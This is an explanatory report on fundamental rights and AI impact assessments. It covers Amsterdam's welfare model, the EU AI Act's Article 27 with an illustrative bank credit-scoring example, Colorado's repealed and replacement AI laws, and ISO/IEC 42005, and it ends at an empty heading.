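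Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a draft letter from Groot Wassink to the city council in 2024, describes how the city tries to prevent bias by its staff. A second person checks every decision on an application, employees can take a course on working without prejudice, and the city does not ask about religion or origin. These measures would do little about the bias the city had measured. The second check applies to the final decision, not to the choice of whom to investigate, and Smart Check had already been biased by nationality even though it left nationality out.

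The assessment was less effective at examining whether the city needed a model at all. The Participation Council had raised that question two months before the first bias results, and the city responded by changing the model's inputs. Amnesty International thinks public bodies should not use AI for decisions of this kind, while the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit would allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions. Bodaar had hoped to show that the city could use AI fairly to evaluate welfare applicants, but now says the city will not use it for that purpose again.

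If the city had used a method like Australia's, which requires officials to list alternatives without AI near the start, it might have looked harder at why applications contained mistakes. Van der Vliet and other advocates complained that recipients had to document every change that might affect their benefits. Simpler rules could have prevented some mistakes without anyone scoring applicants, although national law limits how much a city can simplify them. De Zwart suggested using the technology to look for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model would also make mistakes and need its own assessment, but the people it wrongly picked out would get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

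## The European Union's fundamental rights impact assessment

From 2 December 2027, a European city that wants to use a model like Smart Check will first have to assess how the model could affect people's fundamental rights. Article 27 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires this fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). It covers the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as equality, privacy, education and a fair trial. Some private companies, mainly banks and insurers, will have the same duty.

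### Who has to assess

Article 27 covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk because of what people use them for. Annex III lists these uses, in areas such as education, employment, essential services, policing and migration. Article 27(1), as published in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the systems they use in these areas. Systems used in critical infrastructure, such as software that helps run an electricity grid, are exempt. Other private companies have to assess only the systems they use to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

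Whether an assessment is required therefore depends on who uses the system and for what. A city council that ranks job applicants with AI will need one, while a supermarket that uses the same software will not. An insurer has to assess AI that it uses to price life insurance, but not car insurance.

### What the assessment must contain

Suppose a bank receives 20,000 personal loan applications a year. It plans to buy a system that predicts whether an applicant will fall behind on repayments. The table shows the six items that Article 27(1) requires and what the bank might write for each.

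| Required item | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | The system scores every application, and a loan officer sees the score before deciding |
| How long and how often | Every working day for three years |
| The people and groups it is likely to affect | Applicants and their families, including people returning from parental leave and migrants with short credit histories |
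| The specific risks of harm to them | Refusing people who would have repaid; using private details from their bank statements |
| Human oversight | Which officers can overrule a score, and how the bank trains them |
| What the deployer will do if harm occurs | Who can suspend the system, how applicants complain, and how the bank reopens past refusals |

The list omits the reasons for using AI and the alternatives to it, which Australian officials have to consider near the start and which Amsterdam's welfare recipients wanted the city to discuss. The last item concerns what happens once a risk has materialised, so a deployer could complete it with a good complaints procedure and no plan to prevent harm. When the European Parliament first proposed the FRIA in June 2023, it wanted detailed mitigation plans and an account of the harms likely to affect marginalised people, according to *Zooming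 in on AI*, an article by the law firm A&O Shearman.

The deployer has to finish the assessment before it first uses the system. Under the later paragraphs, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, a deployer may in similar cases rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. It must update the information if it "considers" that any of the six items has changed. The duty to update therefore depends on the deployer's own judgement, and there is no fixed date for a review. If the bank's customers gradually changed and nobody at the bank noticed, Article 27 would not require the bank to check.

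Article 27 then requires the deployer to send the results on a standard form to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The article does not require the deployer to wait for the authority's approval. An authority can excuse a deployer from sending the results in a few urgent cases under Article 46(1), for example to protect public security or people's lives.

The public will see less of an assessment than the market surveillance authority does. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database and include a summary of the FRIA's findings, although entries on policing and migration go into a restricted section. Private banks have no such duty, so a rejected loan applicant may never learn what the bank's assessment found.

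### Why the start date moved

Deployers originally had to comply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act's timetable in Article 113. The amended article, reproduced in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gives separate start dates to Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 27 is in Section 3.

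The new date for the uses listed in Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. High-risk AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, but Article 27 does not apply to those products.

The EU's stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to slides in a Council of the European Union working paper, no AI system legally counts as high-risk until Section 1 applies. Other rights that depend on this classification therefore have no practical effect either, including the right under Article 86 to an explanation of certain decisions.

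The delay may last much longer for some systems. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, until their design changes significantly. A bank that installs a scoring system in the autumn of 2027 might therefore not have to assess it for years. The Act sets a final deadline for systems intended for public authorities, but not for private lenders' systems.

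There was still a good practical reason to postpone Article 27. Deployers have to report their results on an official template, and by August 2026 the European Commission had not published even a draft.

### The Commission's draft template

The draft template for the assessment appeared on 16 November 2026. The Commission's AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The template is a questionnaire that guides deployers through the six items in Article 27(1). A draft explanatory notice covers which deployers need an assessment, when they need it and how their duties relate to the provider's. Once the Commission adopts the template, deployers will have to use it, and they will be able to fill it in online on the AI Act's information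 platform.

Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office has also asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the template on one of their own systems. If too many apply, it may choose among them to balance countries, uses and sizes of organisation.

This is a sensible step, which the NHS does not appear to have completed for its own impact assessment. But volunteers will probably be better prepared than the average deployer, so the trial may underestimate how hard the form is to complete. And if each participant assesses only its own system, the trial won't show whether two organisations would give the same answers about the same system. The AI Office could test this with little effort by giving several participants the same invented case.

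### Mantelero's method: a separate rating for each right

Article 27 requires deployers to identify risks but gives no method for judging their size. One method comes from Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin. His paper *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) examines the duty's legal origins and the elements of a model template. His later guidance note, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), adapts the method for researchers applying for EU funding. The Commission's research department published the note in May 2026, with a warning that it is not official EU guidance. The note does not bind banks, although Mantelero describes the method as aligned with the AI Act.

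An assessor begins by describing the project and identifying which rights it could affect. An annex helps with this by giving examples of AI's possible effects under 35 articles of the Charter. The assessor then rates each right on four questions, as Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, explains:

- How probable is the harm?
- How many people could it reach?
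- How bad would it be?
- How hard would it be to put right?

The first two answers determine the likelihood, and the other two determine the severity. Each rating is low, medium, high or very high, and likelihood and severity together give the level of risk for that right. The assessor then plans how to reduce the risk and rates it again to find the residual risk. The method uses no numerical scores, and the assessor never combines the levels for different rights into a total or an average.

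The scale has four levels and no midpoint, so an unsure assessor has to decide whether a risk belongs in the upper or lower half. But people can interpret words like "high" differently, so the method works only if the assessor records the evidence behind each rating.

### A credit-scoring system before and after mitigation

The bank could apply this method to non-discrimination, data protection and consumer protection. Mantelero's annex lists AI credit scoring among the uses that can affect consumer protection. The example below uses invented figures and replaces the tables in the guidance note with a simpler rule: the level of risk equals the severity, lowered one step if the likelihood is low and raised one step if the likelihood is very high.

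The bank starts with non-discrimination. It tests the system on past applications, which include 600 a year from people who recently took parental leave, most of them women. The system would refuse 45 per cent of these applicants, compared with 20 per cent of others with similar incomes and debts, a difference of 150 refusals a year. This happens because the system treats a break in employment as a sign of risk, although the bank's past borrowers who had taken parental leave repaid as reliably as anyone else.

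The bank rates the likelihood as high, because it has already found the problem in its own test and a quarter of the group would be refused a loan they would otherwise get. It also rates the severity as high, because someone who is refused may have to borrow elsewhere at a much higher rate, and a later apology would not reimburse the interest.

The rating depends on which people the bank counts. If it counted all 20,000 applicants, the 150 refusals would amount to less than 1 per cent, and it might rate the likelihood of harm as low. The assessor should use the group at risk as the base, because otherwise almost any harm to a minority will look small.

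For data protection, the bank finds that the system reads two years of transactions from every applicant's account. These transactions can reveal a person's religion, illnesses or trade union membership. The likelihood is very high because the intrusion happens to every applicant, and the bank rates its severity as medium.

For consumer protection, the bank looks at mistakes in credit records, such as a debt still listed after the applicant has paid it. The refusal letter says only that the score was too low, so the applicant can't tell that there is a mistake to correct. The bank rates both likelihood and severity as medium.

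It then makes three changes. The provider adjusts the system to treat parental leave as continuous employment, and in a new test the refusal rate for people returning from leave falls to 21 per cent, or six extra refusals a year. The bank sends the system monthly totals of income and spending instead of individual transactions. It also tells applicants in refusal letters which information lowered their score, and staff must correct mistakes and rescore the application within five working days.

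| Right | Likelihood before | Severity before | Risk before | Likelihood after | Severity after | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | High | High | **High** | Low | High | **Medium** |
| Data protection | Very high | Medium | **High** | Medium | Low | **Low** |
| Consumer protection | Medium | Medium | **Medium** | Medium | Low | **Low** |

The change for parental leave makes discrimination less likely, but the severity remains high because the change does nothing for people the system still wrongly refuses. The new letters make the harm from mistakes in credit records less severe, because applicants can now get them corrected quickly, but the records will contain as many mistakes as before.

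The residual ratings are predictions, so the bank would have to check after launch whether the refusal rate for people returning from leave stays near 21 per cent and whether staff correct mistakes within five days.

### What an average would hide

Suppose that the bank made the last two changes but did not fix the problem with parental leave, and that later evidence raised the risk of discrimination to very high. If low counts as 1 and very high as 4, the average for the three rights is (4 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 2, which is medium. The bank could reduce the average by assessing five more rights that the system hardly affects and rating each one low. The average would then be (4 + 7) ÷ 8, or about 1.4, which is closer to low than to medium, even though the bank would still refuse the same people.

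Averaging lets a benefit to one person offset harm to another. If the bank refuses a woman because she took parental leave, its careful handling of other applicants' transactions does not help her. The arithmetic is also dubious, because nobody has shown that the step from low to medium is as large as the step from high to very high. Canada's questionnaire has a similar weakness because it adds up points from different areas.

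Separate ratings do not settle what to do when protecting one right puts another at risk. To find out whether its system disadvantages an ethnic minority, the bank would need data on applicants' ethnicity, which increases the risk to data protection. The AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment extends this to deployers in exceptional cases where it is strictly necessary, which removes part of the legal obstacle to monitoring that researchers described at the FINDHR conference in 2025. The bank would still have to decide whether its reasons for collecting the data were good enough, and it should record the effect on both rights.

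### The Catalan data protection authority's free tool

The Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) has released free software based on a closely related method. Mantelero also led the working group that developed this method. Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that version 1.0.0 came out on 7 October 2026 for Windows, macOS and Linux, in Catalan, Spanish and English.

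The software takes the user through six steps. The user enters the system's name, owner and underlying AI models, then answers six questions about the system and selects the rights it could affect. For each right, the user gives the four ratings and describes mitigation measures, and the software recalculates the residual risk. It runs on the user's computer without a remote connection, so an organisation can enter confidential details about a system before launch. It exports the report as a PDF or Word document, which makes it harder to compare many assessments than a machine-readable record would.

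The software can make assessments more consistent in form, but it cannot check whether the answers are true. APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. If the bank never tested how its system treats people returning from parental leave, it could rate the risk of discrimination as low and still get a well-organised report.

APDCAT's evidence concerns the method, which is older than the program. When APDCAT presented the method to the Catalan parliament in January 2025, it said the working group had used the method to assess four real cases. The Polytechnic University of Turin concluded from these cases that assessors could avoid long checklists. Later that year APDCAT's data protection officer, Joana Marí Cardona, said that Croatia, Brazil and the Basque Country were using the model as a reference, which could mean anything from reading it to adopting it. The four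 cases show that people can complete the procedure, but comparing the systems' predicted effects with their actual effects would give better evidence that it works.

Mantelero wrote the Commission department's note, led the Catalan group and advised FRA, which contributed to the official template. The similarity between the Catalan method and the note is therefore not independent support for either. DigiMed's *FRA Expert Meeting on Assessing High-Risk AI* (2025) reports that Mantelero argued for an assessment based on expertise at FRA's October 2024 meeting.

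### How the FRIA fits with a DPIA

The bank will almost certainly also need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), because it uses personal data to make important decisions about people. Under Article 27(4), the FRIA complements the DPIA. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains that a deployer can rely on its DPIA wherever it already covers the required information. For example, the bank would not have to describe its data storage twice.

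In principle, a DPIA already covers all of people's rights and freedoms. Mantelero argues that assessors in practice pay limited attention to rights other than data protection, and that they obscure their reasoning about those other rights by justifying their decisions with data protection categories. The bank's DPIA could show that the bank collects employment history lawfully, stores it securely and deletes it on time, without revealing that the system penalises parental leave.

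A DPIA must also examine whether the data processing is necessary and proportionate, which Article 27 does not require. The bank would therefore have to consider whether it needs two years of transactions or whether three months would be enough. For this reason, the two assessments are best done together. In DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a combined form from Catalonia, the assessor describes the system and the organisations involved once, then works out whether each assessment is required. The form includes a heading for the opinions of the people whose data the system uses. It is 64 pages long, so an assessor who has avoided long checklists in another document may still find them here.

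In APDCAT's interview *Entrevista Alessandro Mantelero FRIA*, Mantelero says that there are very few experts in fundamental rights assessment and that data protection officers, who already know DPIAs, are the most suitable people to do it. With the right training, those in the Catalan group managed well. But if assessors tend to see every right in terms of data protection, giving the job to data protection officers could preserve that habit. The bank's officer would need help from someone who knows discrimination law and someone who can test the model.

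### What the deployer needs from the provider

A provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life and give deployers instructions for use. Article 27 requires deployers to take the provider's information into account when they identify harms, and to follow the instructions on human oversight. The bank therefore needs to know the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the input data it requires, the circumstances in which it could threaten people's rights, and how staff should interpret and overrule its scores. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe, "when appropriate", how the system performs for particular groups.

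Because of that qualification, a bank might not receive results for people returning from parental leave. The provider might decide they were not appropriate to include, or might never have calculated them. The bank would do better to require these results in its contract, along with notice of every update and permission to run its own tests. Barcelona's employment agency got none of these from its recruitment platform and could not find out how the software matched candidates.

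Even a candid provider can't write the whole assessment. It may have tested the system on salaried workers in large cities, while the bank lends mainly to seasonal workers on the coast. It also can't know whether the bank's loan officers have two minutes or 20 to examine each application. If the bank relied on the provider's assessment without checking these points, it would repeat the mistake of New York employers that published audits containing no data on their own applicants.

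### Few private deployers, and no duty to consult

*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. Covering public services is easiest to defend, since someone who depends on welfare cannot apply to another provider. Credit and insurance are reasonable additions because a refusal can affect someone's life for years. The exemption for private employers is much harder to explain. Someone repeatedly rejected by recruitment software may lose more than someone refused a bank loan, and many employers could be using the same software.

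Employers still have to obey discrimination law, and providers have to assess the risks of recruitment systems. An employer that wants to rank applicants with AI will usually need to complete a DPIA first, which should cover the risk of discrimination. But if Mantelero is right about how assessors use DPIAs, many employers will concentrate on data protection and give discrimination little attention.

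Article 27 does not require deployers to consult the people affected. The Act's introductory text only recommends it, and Timelex's *Unlocking Ethical AI* says the law encourages consultation on public-sector AI with representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. In response, the preprint *Proposing PaFRIA* sets out a participatory version of the assessment for deployers of high-risk systems.

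Requiring consultation for every routine purchase would be hard, and Amsterdam's experience shows that an organisation can consult people and then go ahead despite their objections. But the bank could learn a lot from a few conversations, because its staff might not otherwise think to test for discrimination against people returning from parental leave. A reasonable compromise would be to require consultation when the risk to any right is high before mitigation, and to make the deployer record what it changed as a result.

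### Self-assessment without a limit on risk

The organisation that wants to use the system also rates its risks, and the authority receives the results without having to approve them. How well this works therefore depends on whether the authority reads the forms and questions implausible ones. FRA (2025) called on the EU and its member states to give oversight bodies enough money, staff and technical support. New York's experience suggests that this support matters, since the city's officials missed most of the problems at the companies they checked.

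Article 27 also sets no level of risk at which a deployer must stop. The bank in the example could leave the risk of discrimination rated high, describe its complaints procedure and submit the form. Its FRIA could be complete even if the bank was breaking discrimination law. Mantelero's four levels make such a decision more visible but do not forbid it, and banks could rate the same risk differently. One might rate the likelihood of six extra refusals among 600 applicants as low, while another might rate it as medium because there would be six more every year.

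Setting exact numerical limits for all rights would be a mistake, since an error rate that is acceptable for a loan could be too high for a decision to remove a child from a family. Regulators could still publish worked examples for common uses, showing what evidence they would expect for a low rating. Deployers could also set their own limits before testing, which would make it harder to relabel a disappointing result as medium. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns against reducing the assessment to a checklist, a risk that will grow once the official template becomes an online form.

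### The burden on small organisations

The main argument against a stricter duty is its cost. Most EU companies are small or medium-sized, and the 2026 amendment repeatedly refers to their compliance burden. Small public bodies have the same difficulty. A town with one part-time data protection officer cannot easily find a specialist in fundamental rights, and if the assessment is too demanding, the town may copy another town's answers or give up a useful system.

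FRA's director, Sirpa Rautio, said in a press release that assessing risks to rights is good for business because it builds trust and gives companies legal certainty. She welcomed simpler rules, "but not at the expense of fundamental rights". The agency's report draws on interviews with providers, deployers and experts in several EU countries. Interviews can show what organisations find difficult, but they are weak evidence that assessments pay for themselves. The better argument for assessments is that an organisation too small to examine a system's effects may also be unable to notice when the system harms people.

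Sharing assessments could save considerable time. Suppose 150 small towns buy the same software for assigning children to schools, and a full assessment takes 60 hours. Working separately, the towns would spend 9,000 hours. If one team spent 50 hours on the parts that are the same everywhere, and each town spent ten hours on its own families, schools and staff, the total would be 1,550 hours. Article 27 already allows deployers to reuse assessments in similar cases. The danger is that towns will skip the local work and miss problems it might have revealed, such as the nearest school being across a river with no bus in winter.

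## Colorado's repealed duty to assess high-risk AI

The EU exempts most private employers from its impact assessment. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required assessments from private employers, landlords, lenders and many other businesses. The state postponed the act, then replaced it in May 2026 with a law that gives individuals notices and a chance for human review but requires no assessment.

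### What the 2024 act required

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. It required deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability.

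They also had to complete an impact assessment that covered:

- the system's purpose, intended uses, setting and benefits
- any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce it
- the categories of data the system processed, and its outputs
- any data the deployer had used to customise the system
- the metrics used to evaluate its performance, and its known limitations
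- what the deployer told people about the system
- monitoring and safeguards after launch

Deployers had to analyse only the risk of discrimination. They did not have to consult anyone or consider privacy, alternatives to AI or mistakes that affected every group equally. The assessment had to include only what they reasonably knew or could obtain, so an employer that had never compared results for men and women might have described the risk in general terms. A separate, stricter duty required deployers to review each system at least once a year to make sure that it was not causing algorithmic discrimination. The act set no method for this review, but it would be hard to do properly without comparing groups.

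Deployers had to complete an assessment when they started using a system, at least once a year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. One assessment could cover several comparable systems, and an assessment done for another law counted if it was similar in scope. Providers had to supply the necessary documentation, including how they had evaluated the system's performance and reduced discrimination. Although they could withhold trade secrets, a documentation rule like this would have helped Barcelona's employment agency.

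The law required deployers to keep every assessment for at least three years after a system's final deployment. It allowed the state attorney general to demand the assessments but exempted them from Colorado's open records law, so the public would have seen only a summary on the deployer's website of the types of high-risk systems it used and how it managed the risk of discrimination. A deployer that discovered discrimination would have had 90 days to notify the attorney general.

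Businesses with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees were exempt from the assessment if they used the system as its provider intended and did not train it on their own data. They did have to show consumers any comparable assessment they had received from the provider. A job applicant might therefore have been able to read an assessment of the software used by a firm of 30 people, but not of the software used by a company of 3,000. Insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms and banks that regulators examined under equivalent rules counted as compliant. The act also exempted systems approved by federal agencies and some health-care recommendations that a clinician had to act on.

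### Delay and replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it, according to the National Law Review. Legislators could not agree on how to improve it. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* reports that a special session in August 2025 moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 but did not change the act's substance.

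Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the act in federal court, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that this was the Trump administration's first move in court to limit states' power to regulate AI. On 27 April 2026, after both sides had asked for a pause, the court temporarily barred the attorney general from enforcing the act. The order also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session.

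The legislature passed the replacement on 9 May, and Polis signed it five days later. The three main sponsors of the 2024 act supported it. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), usually called SB 189, drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme, the impact assessment, the yearly review, the public summary and the duty to report discrimination. Providers must still describe a tool's intended uses, training data and known risks, but no longer have to explain how they tested it for discrimination.

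SB 189 instead requires deployers to tell people that they use such tools, explain unfavourable decisions, let people correct their data and offer human review. Deployers must keep records of compliance for three years after each decision. The law covers a tool if its output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking applicants. This test is broader than the one in New York's Local Law 144. Small businesses are not exempt, but most health-care organisations are, except as employers.

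### Whether the duty ever applied

Lawyers often write as though the 2024 act never came into force. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026) says it "will not take effect", and Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) calls it "never implemented".

The second description is more accurate. SB 189, including its repeal of the old text, takes effect on 1 January 2027, except for a few provisions that are mostly about rulemaking. It does not postpone the 2024 act's start date of 30 June 2026. Read literally, the two laws therefore required deployers to complete assessments in the second half of 2026. In August the Colorado Department of Law (2026) still cited a power from the 2024 act as part of its authority to write new rules, which is consistent with this reading but does not prove it.

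Deployers could ignore the duty in practice because only the attorney general could enforce it, and the court had ordered him not to. The order covers anything deployers do until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The legislature's nonpartisan analysts understand that this pause will last until the attorney general has finished his rules and the court has ruled (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note*, 2026). The rules were still in draft in late October, so a company that skipped its assessment in 2026 will probably never face a penalty. Enforcement of SB 189 may start late for the same reason. The public has no right to see any assessments that companies did complete.

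### The case against mandatory assessments

Businesses had good reason to think the act was too broad. A "substantial factor" was anything generated by AI that assisted in a decision and could alter its outcome. An AI summary of a CV could meet that definition if it left out the applicant's best job. Legislative Council Staff note that many ordinary software products have added generative AI since 2024. A software update could therefore have made a company the deployer of a high-risk system. SB 189 excludes tools that only summarise information for a person to review.

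If the attorney general sued a deployer that had complied with the act, the court would presume that the deployer had taken reasonable care. That presumption did not apply in private discrimination cases. As with New York's published audits, an applicant's lawyer could use a candid assessment as evidence, which would encourage companies to write vague ones. Each violation of the act could cost up to $20,000.

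The burden would have been heaviest for businesses just above the size limit, because an assessment takes about as much work whether a company has 60 employees or 6,000. Suppose that assessing three tools takes 120 hours a year at $100 an hour, or $12,000. That is $200 per employee for the smaller company and $2 for the larger one. A lender with 30 employees could also lose its exemption by training a model on its own loan records.

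In his call for the 2025 special session, quoted by the television station Denver7, Polis said the act "inadvertently imposes high costs" on governments and businesses. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many people in the technology industry expected companies to avoid doing business in Colorado.

### What officials thought it would cost

The official estimates cover only the state's own costs, and they changed greatly. In 2024 the legislature's analysts budgeted no extra money for state agencies because they assumed the act did not apply to any existing state system. Most of those systems used fixed rules written by people to calculate benefits or determine eligibility.

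In 2025 the state's budget director estimated that the act would cost the state $2.5 million to $5 million a year, and Polis said the cost could reach $6 million, according to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*. Officials do not appear to have published the calculation. "I just don't get it," said Representative Brianna Titone, one of the act's sponsors, who remembered the lower 2024 estimate. The spread of generative AI in office software may explain part of the increase, since the state's technology office had to list these products and evaluate their risks.

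The analysts estimated that SB 189 would cost $56,286, all in its first year, mostly to pay an assistant attorney general to work part-time on the rules. They counted only spending beyond the existing budget, which they assumed already had enough money to begin carrying out the 2024 act, so the estimate is not evidence that replacing the assessment saved the state millions.

None of these figures includes private companies' costs. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that the state has not estimated what the new rules will cost businesses either, and asks for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. The complaint is fair, but the case for repeal is also weaker because nobody seems to have officially estimated what the assessments would have cost businesses or how much discrimination they would have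 prevented.

### The case for mandatory assessments

Without a duty to assess, a company may not look for discrimination until somebody sues. Notices to individuals do little to change this. Suppose an employer's software rejects 600 of 1,000 applicants over 50 and 400 of 1,000 younger ones. Each rejected applicant gets an accurate letter saying, for example, that they have no recent training. A manager who reviews 20 of these decisions may correct a few mistakes without noticing that older people are rejected more often. An older applicant would need the totals for each age group to know whether she had a case, but she might have to sue to get them.

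The employer already has those totals and could compare them in an afternoon. SB 189 leaves the employer liable for unlawful discrimination under existing law, but it does not require anyone to make the comparison.

In October 2026, the consumer group EPIC and two other organisations asked the state to strengthen the draft rules. EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams told a public hearing that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Stronger rules could improve the notices and reviews, but these would still be a poor substitute for examining everyone's results together.

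The repealed assessment was not well designed for this either. The employer would have written it privately, and the act did not explicitly require a comparison of rejection rates. Legislators could have replaced the assessment with a requirement to make that comparison every year and keep the results, which would have addressed much of the concern about discrimination with far less work.

### What a rejected applicant can learn

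The table compares what the two laws give someone whom an employer rejects with the help of AI.

| | 2024 act | SB 189 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | A notice, sent directly if possible, describing the system and its purpose | A notice that the employer uses such a tool, which can be a public posting or link |
| After the rejection | The main reasons, and how far the AI contributed | Within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the tool's role |
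| Data used | Types and sources | On request, types and sources, with the tool's name, version and provider |
| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Inaccurate personal data, but not scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | If "commercially reasonable", by a trained person who can change the decision |
| The employer's checks for discrimination | A summary of how it manages the risk | Nothing |

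In some ways the applicant is better off under SB 189. She is entitled to an explanation by a deadline, and the provider's name could help her if she sues. If she gets a review, the reviewer must consider the available evidence and not simply accept the software's output. But an employer with thousands of applicants may argue that reviewing every rejection is not commercially reasonable.

The attorney general's rules may restore the requirement to give the main reasons for a rejection. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) says the August draft would require employers to explain those reasons in detail and describe what any human reviewers did. Employers could not use a tool for decisions in Colorado if its vendor could not supply the reasons behind an individual result. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations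 for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* (2026) adds that the notice would have to disclose any scores, inferences or missing information that led to the outcome. Under such rules, an applicant could learn more about her own case than under the 2024 act, but still nothing about how the software treats people like her.

### Assessments in other states

California does require private companies to assess some automated decisions, through regulations under its main privacy law. Covered businesses must weigh the benefits of certain risky uses of personal information against the risks to people's privacy. These uses include automated decisions about jobs, housing and loans. For uses that began before 2026, businesses have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment.

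The privacy law applies mainly to larger businesses and those that trade in data. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the thresholds are annual revenue of about $28 million, personal information on 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information. California's rules on automated decisions cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human judgement, so an employer can avoid them by having someone who understands the score consider the other evidence and make the decision. The employer may still need a risk assessment for another reason, such as handling sensitive data.

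Colorado's privacy law, like those of Virginia and Connecticut, still requires assessments of some profiling that could treat people unfairly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that companies covered by the Colorado law must also disclose whether they have evaluated certain profiling systems for accuracy, fairness or bias. But the three laws generally do not protect people as job applicants. A large Colorado landlord may therefore still have to assess software that scores tenants, while an employer does not have to assess software that scores applicants.

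## Standards and records that make assessments repeatable

Legal duties to assess AI differ from place to place, and legislators can repeal them, as Colorado's did. An organisation that wants a single method can use the international standard ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*. ISO and IEC, which develop standards through committees of national experts, published it in May 2025 for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI.

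ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, so organisations can choose how much of it to follow. *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary by the law firm CMS, lists "key requirements" but also explains that the standard does not require certification. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published as *Information technology* (2023), does set requirements for how an organisation manages AI. One is to assess the consequences for individuals and societies, as *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) notes. An organisation that wants to meet ISO/IEC 42001 can use ISO/IEC 42005 to work out how to do this assessment.

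### What ISO/IEC 42005 covers

BSI, the British standards body, publishes the UK edition. Its contents pages show what an organisation should record:

- the system's functions, purpose, intended uses and unintended uses
- the data and its quality
- the algorithms and models, and how the organisation developed them
- the places and languages in which people will use the system
- the people it directly affects, and others with an interest in it
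- its benefits and harms, including those from failures and foreseeable misuse
- measures to address the harms and benefits

Organisations can do the assessment at several points in a system's life, from design to monitoring after launch. Like Canadian departments, they set their own review schedule. The final draft that ISO/IEC circulated in January 2025 lists possible triggers for reassessment, including a new use or new users, different data, a change in performance, a new law, and a move into another country or sector. It also recommends that organisations reassess before they make the change. This is useful because a team that has already switched to a new model may be reluctant to switch back.

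An organisation can use a shorter assessment to decide whether a system needs a full one. If it assesses only "high-risk" systems, it should write down how it defines that term.

According to CMS, an organisation's procedures should specify who approves the assessment, when someone outside must validate it, and what happens when a use is sensitive or prohibited. A poorly chosen approver, such as a manager whose bonus depends on the launch, could undermine a careful assessment.

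The results then feed into the organisation's general risk management, which a separate standard, ISO/IEC 23894, covers for AI. A severe harm to a person can be overlooked at this stage because it may be only a small risk to the organisation. If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she does not qualify for a benefit, she may never apply or complain, and the benefits office may save money. The office should therefore keep its rating of the harm to her separate from its rating of the risk to itself.

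### What people mean by a repeatable assessment

An assessment can be called repeatable if every team follows the same steps, if a later reader can reconstruct how the team reached its judgement, or if two teams would reach the same result. An organisation can achieve one of these without the others. For example, Canadian officials followed the required steps when they assessed the Employment Insurance model, but a reader cannot tell why they rated its economic impact as "little to no".

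ISO/IEC 42005 is most useful for helping teams follow the same steps. It also helps later readers if the team records its evidence as well as its conclusions. It is less likely to lead two organisations to the same conclusion, because each sets its own thresholds.

### A record for a benefits office's chatbot

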